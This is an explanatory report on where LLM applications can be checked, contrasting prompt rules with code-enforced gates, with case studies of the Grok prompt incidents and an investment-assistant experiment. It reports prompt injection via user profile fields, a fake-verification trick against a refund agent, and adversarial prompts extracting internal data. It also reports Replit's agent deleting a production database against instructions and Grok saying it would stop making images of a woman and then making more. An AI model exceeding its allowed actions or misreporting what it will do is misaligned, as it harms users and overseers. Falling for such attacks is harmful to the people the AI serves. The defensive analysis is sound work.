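# Control points in LLM applications: where a running system can be checked, and what the checks achieve

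## How an LLM application runs and where it can be checked

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and computes which pieces of text are likely to follow. An LLM application is software built around such a model, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding tool. Many are agents, in which the model outputs requests for actions over several steps, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and the software carries them out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this design as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the code around the model that assembles its input, handles its output, runs external tools and tracks the task's progress.

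A single request may pass between the harness and the model many times. The application's control points are the places along the way where someone can observe, change or stop its behaviour. What a check can achieve at a control point depends on what information exists there and who can access it.

### From the customer's message to the model

Suppose a customer asks an airline's assistant to cancel a flight to Los Angeles. The ticket is in basic economy, which the airline lets customers cancel only within 24 hours of booking.

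Three parties build and run an LLM application. The application developer, here the airline's software team, writes the harness and the instructions. The model provider trains the model. The server operator runs the machines on which the model computes. With a closed commercial model, the provider often operates the servers too, and the developer sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A developer who downloads a model with published weights and runs it in-house is also the server operator, and can inspect or alter everything inside the model.

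The harness first assembles the prompt. It puts the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, including the 24-hour rule) before the customer's message, and adds the earlier conversation and a list of available tools. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, separates this assembled input from the wider state of the application, which includes the database, the clock and the stored memory. Even if the booking time is in the database, the model cannot use it until the harness has written it into the input.

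Retrieval fills part of that gap. The harness searches the airline's policy documents and customer records and pastes the results into the prompt. If the search returns last year's fare rules, the model works from those. Retrieved text also goes into the same input as the developer's instructions, and Bai, Liu and colleagues warn in *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* that attackers can plant hostile passages in a document store. The developer can restrict which sources the search covers and log what it returns.

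The model then cuts the assembled text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and runs them through its layers in a computation called the forward pass. Bai and colleagues call interventions at this stage white-box, because they require access to the model's internal numbers. The controls they call black-box act on the model's input, its token choices or its output, and most of them work with a model that a developer can reach only over the internet.

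### How the next token gets picked

The forward pass ends in a list of scores, one for every token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. These scores are the logits. They can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with four candidate tokens for a customer-support agent. The version here drops their least likely candidate and changes shop orders to airline bookings, leaving three candidates with logits of 2.5, 1.35 and 1.0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 12.18, 3.86 and 2.72, which sum to 18.76. Dividing each by the sum gives the middle column of probabilities below.

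| Candidate next token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the booking | 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| escalate to a human | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

(A real model would split each of these phrases into several tokens, and the runs would part ways at the first one that differed.)

The decoder is the procedure that picks a token from the distribution. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable token, so every customer gets a booking lookup. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. With the same logits, about one run in three would then begin with something other than a lookup at T = 1, and about one in eight at T = 0.5. The decoder appends the chosen token to the input and the computation repeats for the next token, so one early difference spreads through the rest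 of the text. This may only change the wording in a chatbot, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that it can change the action an agent takes.

Setting the temperature to zero would mean dividing by zero, so implementations usually decode greedily instead. This removes the deliberate random draw, but runs can still differ. The servers can return slightly different logits for the same text, depending for example on which other requests they process at the same time, and the airline's database may have changed since the last run.

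Whoever runs the decoder can see every logit and can rule out a token by setting its probability to zero before sampling. A developer using a closed model can use only the settings the provider exposes, and sometimes there are very few. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to run all their tests at temperature zero. They had to leave reasoning models, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer, at the providers' defaults because those models offer users no temperature setting.

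### From the model's text to a changed database

Suppose the finished output is a tool call, a structured request that names a cancellation function and a booking number. The harness parses it, and ordinary code can then confirm that the function exists and that the booking number has the right form. If the text is malformed, the harness may ask the model to try again or hand the customer to a human.

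At this stage the harness holds only a proposed tool call, and the booking has not changed. The developer can place a gate here, a check that allows or blocks a proposed tool call before it takes effect. For the Los Angeles flight, the gate would read the booking time from the database, compare it with the current time and block the call if more than 24 hours had passed. Neither the customer's phrasing nor the decoder's random sampling affects that comparison. If the gate allows the call, the function runs and changes the database, subject to the database's own permissions. The result goes back into the model's input for another round, which may end in a message to the customer.

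That message is separate from the database change, so the model can write "your flight is cancelled" when no cancellation took place. A check that reads only the text cannot detect the error.

The last stage is the trace, the stored record of the run. Hydari and Iqbal want it to include the assembled input, the model's output, the parsed action, the tool call and its result, the verdicts of any checks, the retries and the change of state, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

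| Stage | What someone can see | What someone can constrain | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt assembly | instructions, conversation, tool list | what enters the input | developer |
| Retrieval | search query, returned documents | which sources the search covers | developer |
| Forward pass | the model's internal numbers | those numbers, or the weights | server operator, provider |
| Logits | a score for every token | which tokens are possible | server operator; developer only through exposed settings |
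| Sampling | the chosen token | temperature, greedy or random choice | server operator; developer only through exposed settings |
| Output parsing | the complete text | format, retries, fallbacks | developer |
| Tool call | function and arguments | permission, argument values, human approval | developer |
| Database change | records before and after | access rights, validity rules | developer, database administrator |
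| Trace | whatever the developer chose to store | what to record and how long to keep it | developer; provider for its own logs |

The developer of an application on a closed model therefore controls both ends of the path and very little of the middle.

### Monitoring, constraining and the choice of checker

A check can monitor a run, recording what happens or raising an alert while the run continues, or it can constrain the run by changing what can happen. The same comparison of booking time and clock can either log a warning while the cancellation goes through or stop the call. The choice depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. A monitor may be enough for a wrongly cancelled seat that a clerk can restore the next morning, but a refund that has already left the airline's account is harder to recover.

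Checks also differ in how they reach a verdict. Bai and colleagues sort guardrails, the modules that screen a model's inputs or outputs, by mechanism: fixed rules such as keyword lists and text patterns, small trained classifiers, LLMs that act as judges, and mixtures of these. A classifier is a model that scores text or actions for some property, such as harmfulness. It can pick up intent and nuance that a keyword list cannot, but it lets some violations through (misses) and stops some permitted outputs or actions (false blocks).

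Deterministic checks return the same verdict on the same input, but they can also be wrong. A keyword list misses a paraphrase, and Bai and colleagues describe rule-based guardrails as brittle against novel attacks. The 24-hour comparison can give the wrong verdict if the database holds the wrong booking time. The advantage of deterministic checks is that a person can read the rule and work out the verdict beforehand, which is not possible with a trained classifier, even one that gives repeatable answers. Some questions, such as whether "oh, just do it then" amounts to informed consent to losing the fare, can't realistically be written as code, so they need another model or a human to judge them.

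### Rules in text and rules in code

The airline can put its 24-hour rule in the system prompt, in a gate, or in both. Putting it in the prompt is an example of prompt-level practice, which means steering a model with instructions and examples in its input text, with nothing outside the model enforcing them. Putting it in the gate is an example of engineering-style control, which means writing the rule into code, permissions, server settings or schemas (formal descriptions of what data must look like) so that it applies whatever the model outputs.

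Much of the difference comes from how the model chooses tokens. An instruction in the prompt shifts the logits, which can make a forbidden cancellation very improbable but does not by itself reduce its probability to zero. An application that handles enough requests will eventually draw improbable tokens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* that a developer can ask for care in a prompt but cannot use the prompt to enforce permissions, replay actions or roll back damage. Rabanser and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

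Developers' vocabulary has followed this line of thought. Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, describe successive layers, each of which includes the one before. Prompt engineering concerns the wording of a single instruction. Context engineering concerns everything the model receives in one call, including retrieved documents and standing instruction files. Harness engineering concerns the whole cycle in which an agent acts, receives results and acts again. Since June 2026 some practitioners have added loop engineering, which starts and restarts such cycles automatically. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) places the important break between context and harness engineering, because context engineering improves the input to each step but provides no way to verify the outcome or recover from an error, and the harness does.

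Harness engineering includes written instructions as well as code. The programmer Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, used the term early on for the habit of engineering a fix whenever an agent makes a mistake, so that the mistake never recurs. The fix could be a programmed tool or a new line in the instruction file, and Hashimoto reports that such lines almost completely resolved the bad behaviours they addressed. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports less success with text. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI was building a product of about a million lines, all written by a coding agent, and at first put its guidance into one large instruction file. The file left too little room for the task in the agent's input, went out of date and was hard to check automatically. The team cut it to roughly 100 lines of pointers and moved its architectural rules into tests and linters, which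 are programs that scan code for violations. "When documentation falls short, we promote the rule into code," Lopopolo writes. The team still used text to guide the agent, writing the linters' error messages to include repair instructions that went back into the agent's input. Both accounts describe practitioners' experience without a comparison group, and both concern coding, where a test can often settle whether the output is right.

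Broader evidence is consistent with Lopopolo. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding harnesses and compared eight of them with versions from a quarter earlier. Over those three months, rules about behaviour moved from prompt text to configuration. Enforcement still varied enormously. The smallest harness, at about 100 lines, limited only cost and number of steps, whereas OpenAI's Codex combined policy rules, an LLM that reviews approvals and isolation by the operating system. However, people who configure these tools for their own projects rely far more on text. Lulla and colleagues cite a study of 2,853 open-source repositories in which developers overwhelmingly adopted static instruction files and rarely used executable mechanisms. Most systems therefore combine the two kinds of practice, in very different proportions.

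### Three senses of predictability

A natural argument for engineering-style control is that it makes a system more predictable. "Predictable" can mean at least three things: the same request always produces the same text and actions, the system follows certain rules on every run, or it succeeds at its task consistently, so that a customer entitled to a cancellation gets one whichever day they ask.

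The airline assistant could have any one of these without the others. With greedy decoding, controlled servers and a frozen database, it might cancel the wrong booking in exactly the same words every time. With a sound gate, it would never cancel a basic economy ticket after 24 hours, but its replies might vary and it might sometimes fail to complete a cancellation that the rules permit. It might also reliably cancel the right flight but take different steps on each run and skip the identity check that the airline requires.

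Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, scored the consistency of its outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the scores over tasks. Success on all five runs scores 1, four out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five scores 0.04. Failure on all five also scores 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. They measured rule-following separately, as the share of tasks without a violation. They used an LLM to judge violations, so that figure includes the judge's errors.

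Their results show the senses coming apart in practice. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 on general assistant tasks and on simulated airline customer service. The most recent models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Outcome consistency stayed low throughout, even where the temperature was zero, and agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The study used only one harness per benchmark, so a better-built one might have done better. (Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "predictability" for something else again, namely whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.)

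*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures stable success as the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. Two agents with the same average success rate can score very differently on this measure. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth scores 0.90 for five runs. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every run of every task scores 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A developer could route the tasks that the first agent always fails to a human in advance, but the second agent has no such tasks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) accordingly reports task success, consistency and rule compliance separately, with no composite score, and calls for setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

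Auditability is separate from these properties. A system is auditable if an outsider can establish from the surviving record what happened, whether the system kept its rules and who was responsible; a fuller account divides this into five dimensions. An erratic assistant can be easy to audit if its trace is complete, but no assistant can be audited if it stores nothing, however repeatable its behaviour. A gate that refuses a cancellation can log the rule, the booking time and the verdict as one event. If the model declines because of a sentence in its prompt, the trace contains the prompt and the refusal, and the auditor has to infer that the prompt caused the refusal. Bai and colleagues consider runtime controls often easier to audit for individual interactions, because some guardrails output the policy they applied, a risk score and a record of the decision. Such a log entry proves that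 the check ran and what it returned, but the auditor has to find out elsewhere whether the airline wrote the right rule.

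## Rules written in the prompt: the Grok system prompt change of May 2025

An auditor checking whether a company wrote the right rule also has to find out who last changed it and who approved the change. This became a public question for rules written in prompts in May 2025. Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users' posts on Musk's social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt. For several hours afterwards, Grok brought up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations.

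### What changed and how people noticed

xAI's statement, which IT-Online quoted at length, described an unauthorised modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company did not publish the added wording or name the employee. Some of Grok's replies contained what looked like the instruction, but a language model can invent such a quotation, so the exact text remains unknown.

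Users noticed the effects quickly. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast asked for a shortstop's statistics and got a reply about South Africa. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) lists similar replies to questions about video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and received a paragraph on whether white farmers face genocide. Golbeck saw that Grok's replies to different people made nearly identical points, which is unusual for a system that samples its text at random. Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer and mistakenly made it appear far too often.

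xAI said the cause was an instruction added to the system prompt. The harness places the system prompt before every user's message, so the addition shifted the logits in every conversation. The employee may have meant it for a single topic, as Golbeck suspected, but nothing outside the model restricted it to that topic.

The replies had stopped by Thursday, and late that day xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It would also add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. xAI already had a review process, which the employee had circumvented. According to Newsday, this incident was the second such case that year. In February an employee had, without asking anyone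 for confirmation, instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said at the time.

### Later incidents

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, less than two months after the promises, an update to code upstream of the bot added deprecated instructions to its input. Grok began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". The update stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI wrote that it had observed the replies on the morning of 8 July, so the bot apparently kept running for some hours after someone noticed.

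To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt and comparing the outputs. It concluded that a few lines had led Grok to reinforce hate speech in threads that already contained it. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and others were instructions to reflect the tone of a post and to reply like a human.

The programmer Simon Willison, who had been following the published prompts, first suspected a line that encouraged politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Two days later xAI named different lines, which were missing from its public repository, so Willison had been reading an incomplete text. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it went into use. The promised review had a similar gap, because the old instructions were added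 through a code change, and a reviewer who looked only at edits to the prompt file would not have seen them.

The prompt may not have been the whole cause, either. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, found it credulous to blame a prompt update, since small prompt changes do not make other companies' models behave this way. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model. These explanations are compatible: the instructions set off the behaviour, and the model's training determined how far it went.

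Publishing the system prompt worked better a few days later. Users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When someone asked for its surname, it also searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added lines telling Grok to reason independently and not to search when asked about its own identity, and anyone could read the changes on GitHub. xAI later had to add the words "even when asked" to one of the new lines.

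In January 2026, during a scandal over sexualised images that Grok had generated, reporters could again consult the published rules. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* found that xAI had last updated them two months before. The rules prohibited sexual content involving children and gave that prohibition priority over every other instruction. They also instructed Grok to assume good intent and not to treat words such as "girl" as proof that a person was under age. Readers could see that these instructions might conflict, but not what the model would do in a given case. One plaintiff, Ashley St. Clair, told PBS that Grok had replied that it would stop producing images of her and then produced more. The reply was generated text, which could not prevent later runs from producing such images unless the application stored the refusal and checked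 it before making each image.

Even so, xAI disclosed more than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts covered its own website and apps, but not the service developers use to build applications. Willison had reported that these prompts also left out the descriptions of the model's tools. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model.

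### Why an instruction is not a constraint

The model receives the system prompt, the conversation and any retrieved text as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where the developer's text ends and the user's begins, and providers train models to give the developer's text more weight. That priority is a learned tendency, and the rest of the input also affects the output.

Suppose, for example, that under the airline's rule against late cancellations, the model's next token either begins a refusal, with a logit of 4, or begins a cancellation, with a logit of −3. At temperature 1, the probability of cancelling is 1 / (1 + e⁷), or about 0.09%. If a customer then writes that a supervisor has already approved an exception, and this raises the cancellation logit by 3, the probability becomes 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 1.8%. The instruction is still in the prompt and still makes cancellation unlikely,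 but the customer's sentence has made a violation about twenty times as probable. The sentence has no effect on the gate that checks the booking time, because the gate doesn't take the customer's message as input.

A prompt can also include other people's text that the developer doesn't intend as instructions. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location. As Willison recounts, this let Rehberger plant instructions that took effect only for users with a particular name or location. Hiding instructions in text that a model will process is called prompt injection. It was still a problem in August 2026, when Grok repeated inflammatory text from user profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Reviewing employees' edits would not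 prevent these attacks, because the hostile text comes from users.

Developers often respond by ranking their instructions. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system-level instructions, found several papers in which explicit priorities helped keep behaviour consistent. In other studies, models resolved conflicts between instructions with only moderate accuracy, and sometimes followed the lower-priority instruction more reliably than the higher-priority one. Labelling a rule "highest priority" adds another instruction, which the model may not follow.

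### How reliably models follow instructions

Models are less likely to follow every rule in a prompt as the number of rules grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set first word, a set closing sentence, a fixed number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. Code checked every rule, so the results contain no errors from a judging model. The rules appeared in four formats, in either the system prompt or the user's message, with 20 trials for each combination and 4,800 in total. At 80 rules, no essay from any of the five models followed all of them, whatever the format.

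This is less bad than it looks, because a model can follow 19 rules out of 20 and still almost never produce an essay that follows all eighty. If a model keeps each of N rules with probability q, and its failures are independent, it keeps all of them with probability q^N. At q = 0.99, that is 90% for ten rules and 45% for eighty. At q = 0.95, it is 60% for ten and less than 2% for eighty. How much a broken rule matters depends on the rule. A missing word in an essay is trivial, but a payments assistant that breaks its rule about refunds has failed, even if it keeps the other 79.

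Failures are not always independent. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested older models on programming tasks with one to six instructions about coding style. The table compares the share of answers that followed all six instructions with the share expected if failures were independent and equally likely.

| Model | Average success per instruction | Followed all six | Expected if failures were independent and equally likely |
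|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

GPT-4o fits the simple formula almost exactly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed most of the instructions but broke at least one in nearly every answer. It may have almost always broken the same instruction, or rarely managed to satisfy a particular pair together. A developer who identified the problem instruction could enforce it with an automatic code formatter and leave the others in the prompt. Extra reasoning also helped, though not steadily. OpenAI's o3-mini followed all six instructions in 18% of answers at its low reasoning setting, 15% at medium and 37% at high.

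*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) attributes much of the decline to conflict between instructions. The team at IBM built a benchmark with up to ten instructions per request and a tool that scores how strongly the instructions conflict. The scores helped explain where performance fell, so a developer can use the tool to see how a new instruction may affect the existing ones. The team also tried repairing answers after the model had generated them. This usefully raised the rate of instruction-following, by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten, but fell far short of guaranteeing compliance.

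Models also score low in tests on material from real applications. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), an overview of this research, describes the AgentIF benchmark, which combines the system prompts of working agents with user requests. The best model fully met fewer than 30% of the instructions, and models did worst with tool descriptions and complicated condition structures. The overview also concludes that compliance falls as the input and the answer get longer, and over the course of a dialogue. The decline in dialogue probably occurs because the standing instructions become a smaller share of the input while each new turn adds text that may conflict with them.

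Changes to wording and order have less predictable effects. Studies in *Prompt Governance?* found that outputs became less stable when the order of instructions changed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), whose main benchmark covers 36 models, also tested replacing the system prompt. The provider's default prompt tended to work best. An alternative that assigned the model a persona made Qwen3-8B significantly less reliable but had little or no effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Adding an explicit request to follow instructions well did not help. A prompt's success on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

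Training can raise these scores. *Instruction Capacity* reports that training on RECAST, a dataset whose examples contain many more requirements than usual, improved models' performance on complex instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke fewer rules in simulated airline service, where the rules form a coherent policy instead of a list of arbitrary words. An airline with a dozen sensible rules and a 2026 model should expect much better results than the 80-rule essays suggest, but would have to measure them on its own prompt.

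### How teams write and test prompts

Experience does not seem to make developers good at predicting what a prompt will do. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) cites as its main evidence Liang and colleagues' interview study of twenty professional developers. Even those who had written dozens of prompts could not reliably predict how the model would respond. Dingler also cites research in which people judged prompts by reading a handful of outputs, and a study by Shankar and colleagues that found such judgements unreliable even when made carefully.

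Teams that work this way accumulate what Dingler calls "prompt debt": prompts with no owner or tests, and phrases such as "IMPORTANT!!!" whose purpose nobody remembers. Aljohani and Do searched more than 93,000 files of code that connects software to language models for comments in which developers admitted to shortcuts. Shortcuts involving prompts were the most common kind specific to language models. The method can count only problems that developers noticed and wrote down, and Dingler argues that most prompt debt stays invisible until it causes an incident. The static instruction files that Lulla and colleagues found to be common in software repositories could carry the same debt.

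In one such incident, Air Canada's support chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal held the airline to it. Dingler attributes the failure to a lack of evaluation. Tests might have revealed the problem, but they could not have stopped the particular reply the customer received.

Another risk is that the model changes while the prompt stays the same. Dingler cites a study that gave the same task to two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time, and the June 2023 version 51%. A team that keeps perfect records of its prompt but not of the model version could not explain such a drop.

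### Why developers use prompts anyway

Prompts are quick and easy to change. Before models could follow instructions in their input, adapting one to a new task usually meant training it on examples. Now a developer, or a colleague in customer service who cannot program, can rewrite a paragraph and see the result within seconds. xAI's July fixes show how quickly a company can respond to behaviour that nobody foresaw. Hashimoto's experience with instruction files suggests that such fixes can work well when the stakes are modest and someone is watching.

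Many rules also have no practical equivalent in code. An airline may want its assistant to express sympathy to a bereaved customer once, without grovelling, and then offer a human agent. Code can search for the word "funeral", but it cannot tell whether a reply sounds sincere. Grok's instruction to reason independently of its owner's opinions is similarly hard to express in code.

Some rules can be split into a judgement made by a model and an action enforced by code. For example, xAI instructed Grok not to search when someone asks about its identity. A model could judge whether a question is about Grok's identity, and if it is, code could disable the search tool for that request. The model could still misjudge some questions, but those it correctly identified could no longer trigger a search.

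### What versioning, review and regression tests add

Dingler proposes programmatic prompting, which means managing prompts as software, with a written specification, tests, a change history and a way to return to an earlier version. The version record has to cover everything that determines the model's input and behaviour, including templates, examples, the formatting of retrieved documents, temperature and the identity of the model, so storing the prompt in a code file is not enough. Under that definition, the upstream code that changed Grok in July 2025 was part of the prompt and needed the same review as the rest of it.

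The specification usually has to be statistical. A team might require that at least 95% of answers on a reference set have the right format, and run a regression test that repeats the same cases after every change and compares the scores. Even one baseball question in such a test would probably have exposed the May 2025 change to Grok before it reached users, if the change had been required to pass the test before release.

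Testing a prompt costs money each time, unlike most tests of ordinary code. With 200 cases, five samples of each and three model calls per answer, testing each edit to the prompt takes 3,000 calls. Dingler argues that this recurring cost makes teams reluctant to test. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not compare teams that test their prompts routinely with teams that do not.

Passing the test also leaves some risk. If 1,000 test conversations contain no violation, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an assistant that handles 100,000 similar requests a month would break the rule about 300 times a month. This estimate holds only if real customers behave like the test cases, and those trying to get around the rule are the least likely to do so.

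Dingler describes xAI's promises of May 2025 as version control. A change history would help an investigator find out who altered the prompt and when. But xAI already had a review process, and the employee got around it, so what it lacked was enforcement. The company could have configured its servers to reject any system prompt that did not match an approved version. It could also have stored the fully assembled input with each reply, which would have shown the deprecated instructions in July. Both measures are engineering-style controls on the text the model receives. Neither ensures that the model obeys the text. An experiment with an investment-briefing assistant examines whether a model does so by placing identical rules in a prompt and in code.

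## The same rules as prompt text and as code: an investment-briefing assistant

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) describes an assistant that answers business users' questions about listed Korean companies. The first version, a demonstration built during a ten-week AI leadership programme, relied mainly on its prompt to control its behaviour. In the rebuilt version, code determines which facts may enter an answer, which company a question concerns and whether the finished text reaches the reader. The language model only phrases the answer. Because the enforcing code is separate from the model, Ahn and Kim could switch it off, leave the written rules in place and count what it would have blocked.

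### How the rebuilt assistant answers a question

The assistant works from a store of approved facts. The developers register each source document in a manifest that records its issuer, location, company and permitted uses. Software extracts candidate statements from these documents, and a candidate becomes an approved claim only when it has a source link, a company and a claim type. For example, Samsung Electronics' annual filing supplies the claim that the company's 2024 revenue was 300.9 trillion won and its operating income 32.7 trillion. The tested version centres on 25 listed companies in five corporate groups and has 113 approved claims.

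When a question arrives, code works out which company it concerns. Samsung includes separate companies for electronics, batteries and construction, and an answer about one should not use another's figures. The code then selects a few claims about the identified company, plans the sections of the answer and passes everything to a composer. The composer can be a language model or a template engine, which fills fixed sections with the claims without a model.

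The composed text has to meet an answer contract, a list of requirements that code can check. The text must open with an interpretation for the reader, followed by supporting figures, risks, source links and follow-up questions. It must not contain internal identifiers or phrases that recommend buying or selling. Output can be in a valid format and still fail such a contract. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype for summarising shift logs. All its outputs were valid JSON, a common data format, but none met the data contract that dashboards and incoming crews relied on.

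If the model is unavailable or its answer fails validation, the template engine writes the answer instead. The trace records the company, the claims, the model, the check results and whether the template engine wrote the answer.

### One model under three kinds of enforcement

In their main experiment, Ahn and Kim used Claude Sonnet 4 in every condition and varied only what happened to its output. In the prompt-only condition, the model received all the rules as text and its answer went straight to the reader. In the harness condition, code validated the answer and replaced it with a template answer if it failed. In the third condition, an external filter could pass the answer, redact parts of it or refuse, but could not substitute a template.

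Each condition covered the same 40 scenarios three times. Thirty were ordinary questions, such as a request to compare Hyundai Motor's revenue and operating profit in 2024 with the year before. The other ten were adversarial, two for each corporate group. In each pair, one was a demand for a target price and a clear recommendation to buy or sell, and the other was a request for the internal claim identifiers, the processing trace and the raw source text.

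| Condition | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary runs refused (of 90) | Adversarial runs blocked (of 30) | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120/120 |
| External filter | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88/120 |
| Harness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120/120 |

In the prompt-only condition, the model broke the rules once in each of the 30 adversarial runs, where a user asked it to, and never in the 90 ordinary runs. Fifteen of the violations were recommendations and 15 were leaks. Ahn and Kim conclude that the guarantees come from the enforcing code, and that only the harness achieved both safety and full utility.

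### What the violation counts measure

The harness blocks answers that contain recommendation phrasing or internal identifiers, and the experiment then counts the answers that contain either. As long as the gate and the scoring apply the same tests, the experiment must count zero such answers from the harness, whatever the model writes. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a gate for tool calls, acknowledges that its own violation rate of 0.0% "holds by construction", because the gate lets through only the calls that its rules admit.

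A developer wants a gate to give a guarantee by construction, and the zero confirms that no answer got past it. The zero is weaker evidence that the answers contain no investment advice, because a sentence such as "Samsung looks cheap at this level" gives advice without using the words "buy", "sell" or "target price". A separate measure can expose such gaps. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates for tool calls, counted violations with an independent, hand-written checker. In a retail test, 40 violations got past the gate, and 21 of them involved two clauses, on refund destinations and same-item exchanges, that the gate's rules did not include.

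The check might also overcount violations in the prompt-only condition. An answer such as "I can't give you a target price or tell you to buy or sell" follows the rule but contains the forbidden phrases. Ahn and Kim report no human review of the 30 flagged answers, so it is unclear whether any were refusals of this kind.

The 30 runs also provide less evidence than 30 independent runs would, because they repeat ten prompts that follow two templates. If all 30 are treated as independent, the difference between prompt-only and harness is highly significant (p < 0.001). A simple sign test gives p = 0.002 on the ten prompts and p = 0.5 on the two templates. The experiment is convincing evidence that this model complied with these requests, but much weaker evidence about other attacks, such as coaxing a recommendation out of the model over several turns.

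Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models break rules less often. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives a more recent estimate of how much a written policy achieves. In episodes designed to provoke a violation, agents without the policy made forbidden tool calls more than 98% of the time. With the policy in the prompt, the rate was roughly 13 to 15%, which is a large improvement but still far too high for a rule about payments. A separate guard model trained on such policies reduced it to about 8%. (This last comparison is uneven, because the guard judged fixed proposals whereas the agent could revise its own.)

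Developers also see the weakness in practice. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui recounts that a Salesforce engineer testing a refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted the phrase as proof of identity and prepared the refund. Salesforce sells software for building such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but the failure resembles the ones in Ahn and Kim's adversarial runs.

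### Where the utility scores come from

The prompt-only condition also scored 120 out of 120 for utility, so an answer that leaked internal data still counted as useful. The filter scored 88, which is 120 minus the 32 runs it refused. The utility score apparently measures little more than whether the reader received an answer.

This makes the external filter look worse than it was. Of its 32 lost points, 28 came from adversarial prompts, where a refusal is arguably the right response to a user who demands a target price. On ordinary questions it refused four runs out of 90, and by Ahn and Kim's test that difference from the harness could be chance (p = 0.13). The filter and the harness's gate were both deterministic code, and they differed mainly in what the reader saw after a rejection. A filter with the harness's template answers might have scored about as well.

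Ahn and Kim do not report how many of the harness's 120 answers came from the template, but their other results allow a rough estimate. In a separate test on the same 30 ordinary questions, Claude Sonnet 4's output failed validation in 16 of 90 runs. If the model's output also broke a rule in all 30 adversarial runs, as it did in the prompt-only condition, about 46 of the 120 answers, or 38%, came from the template.

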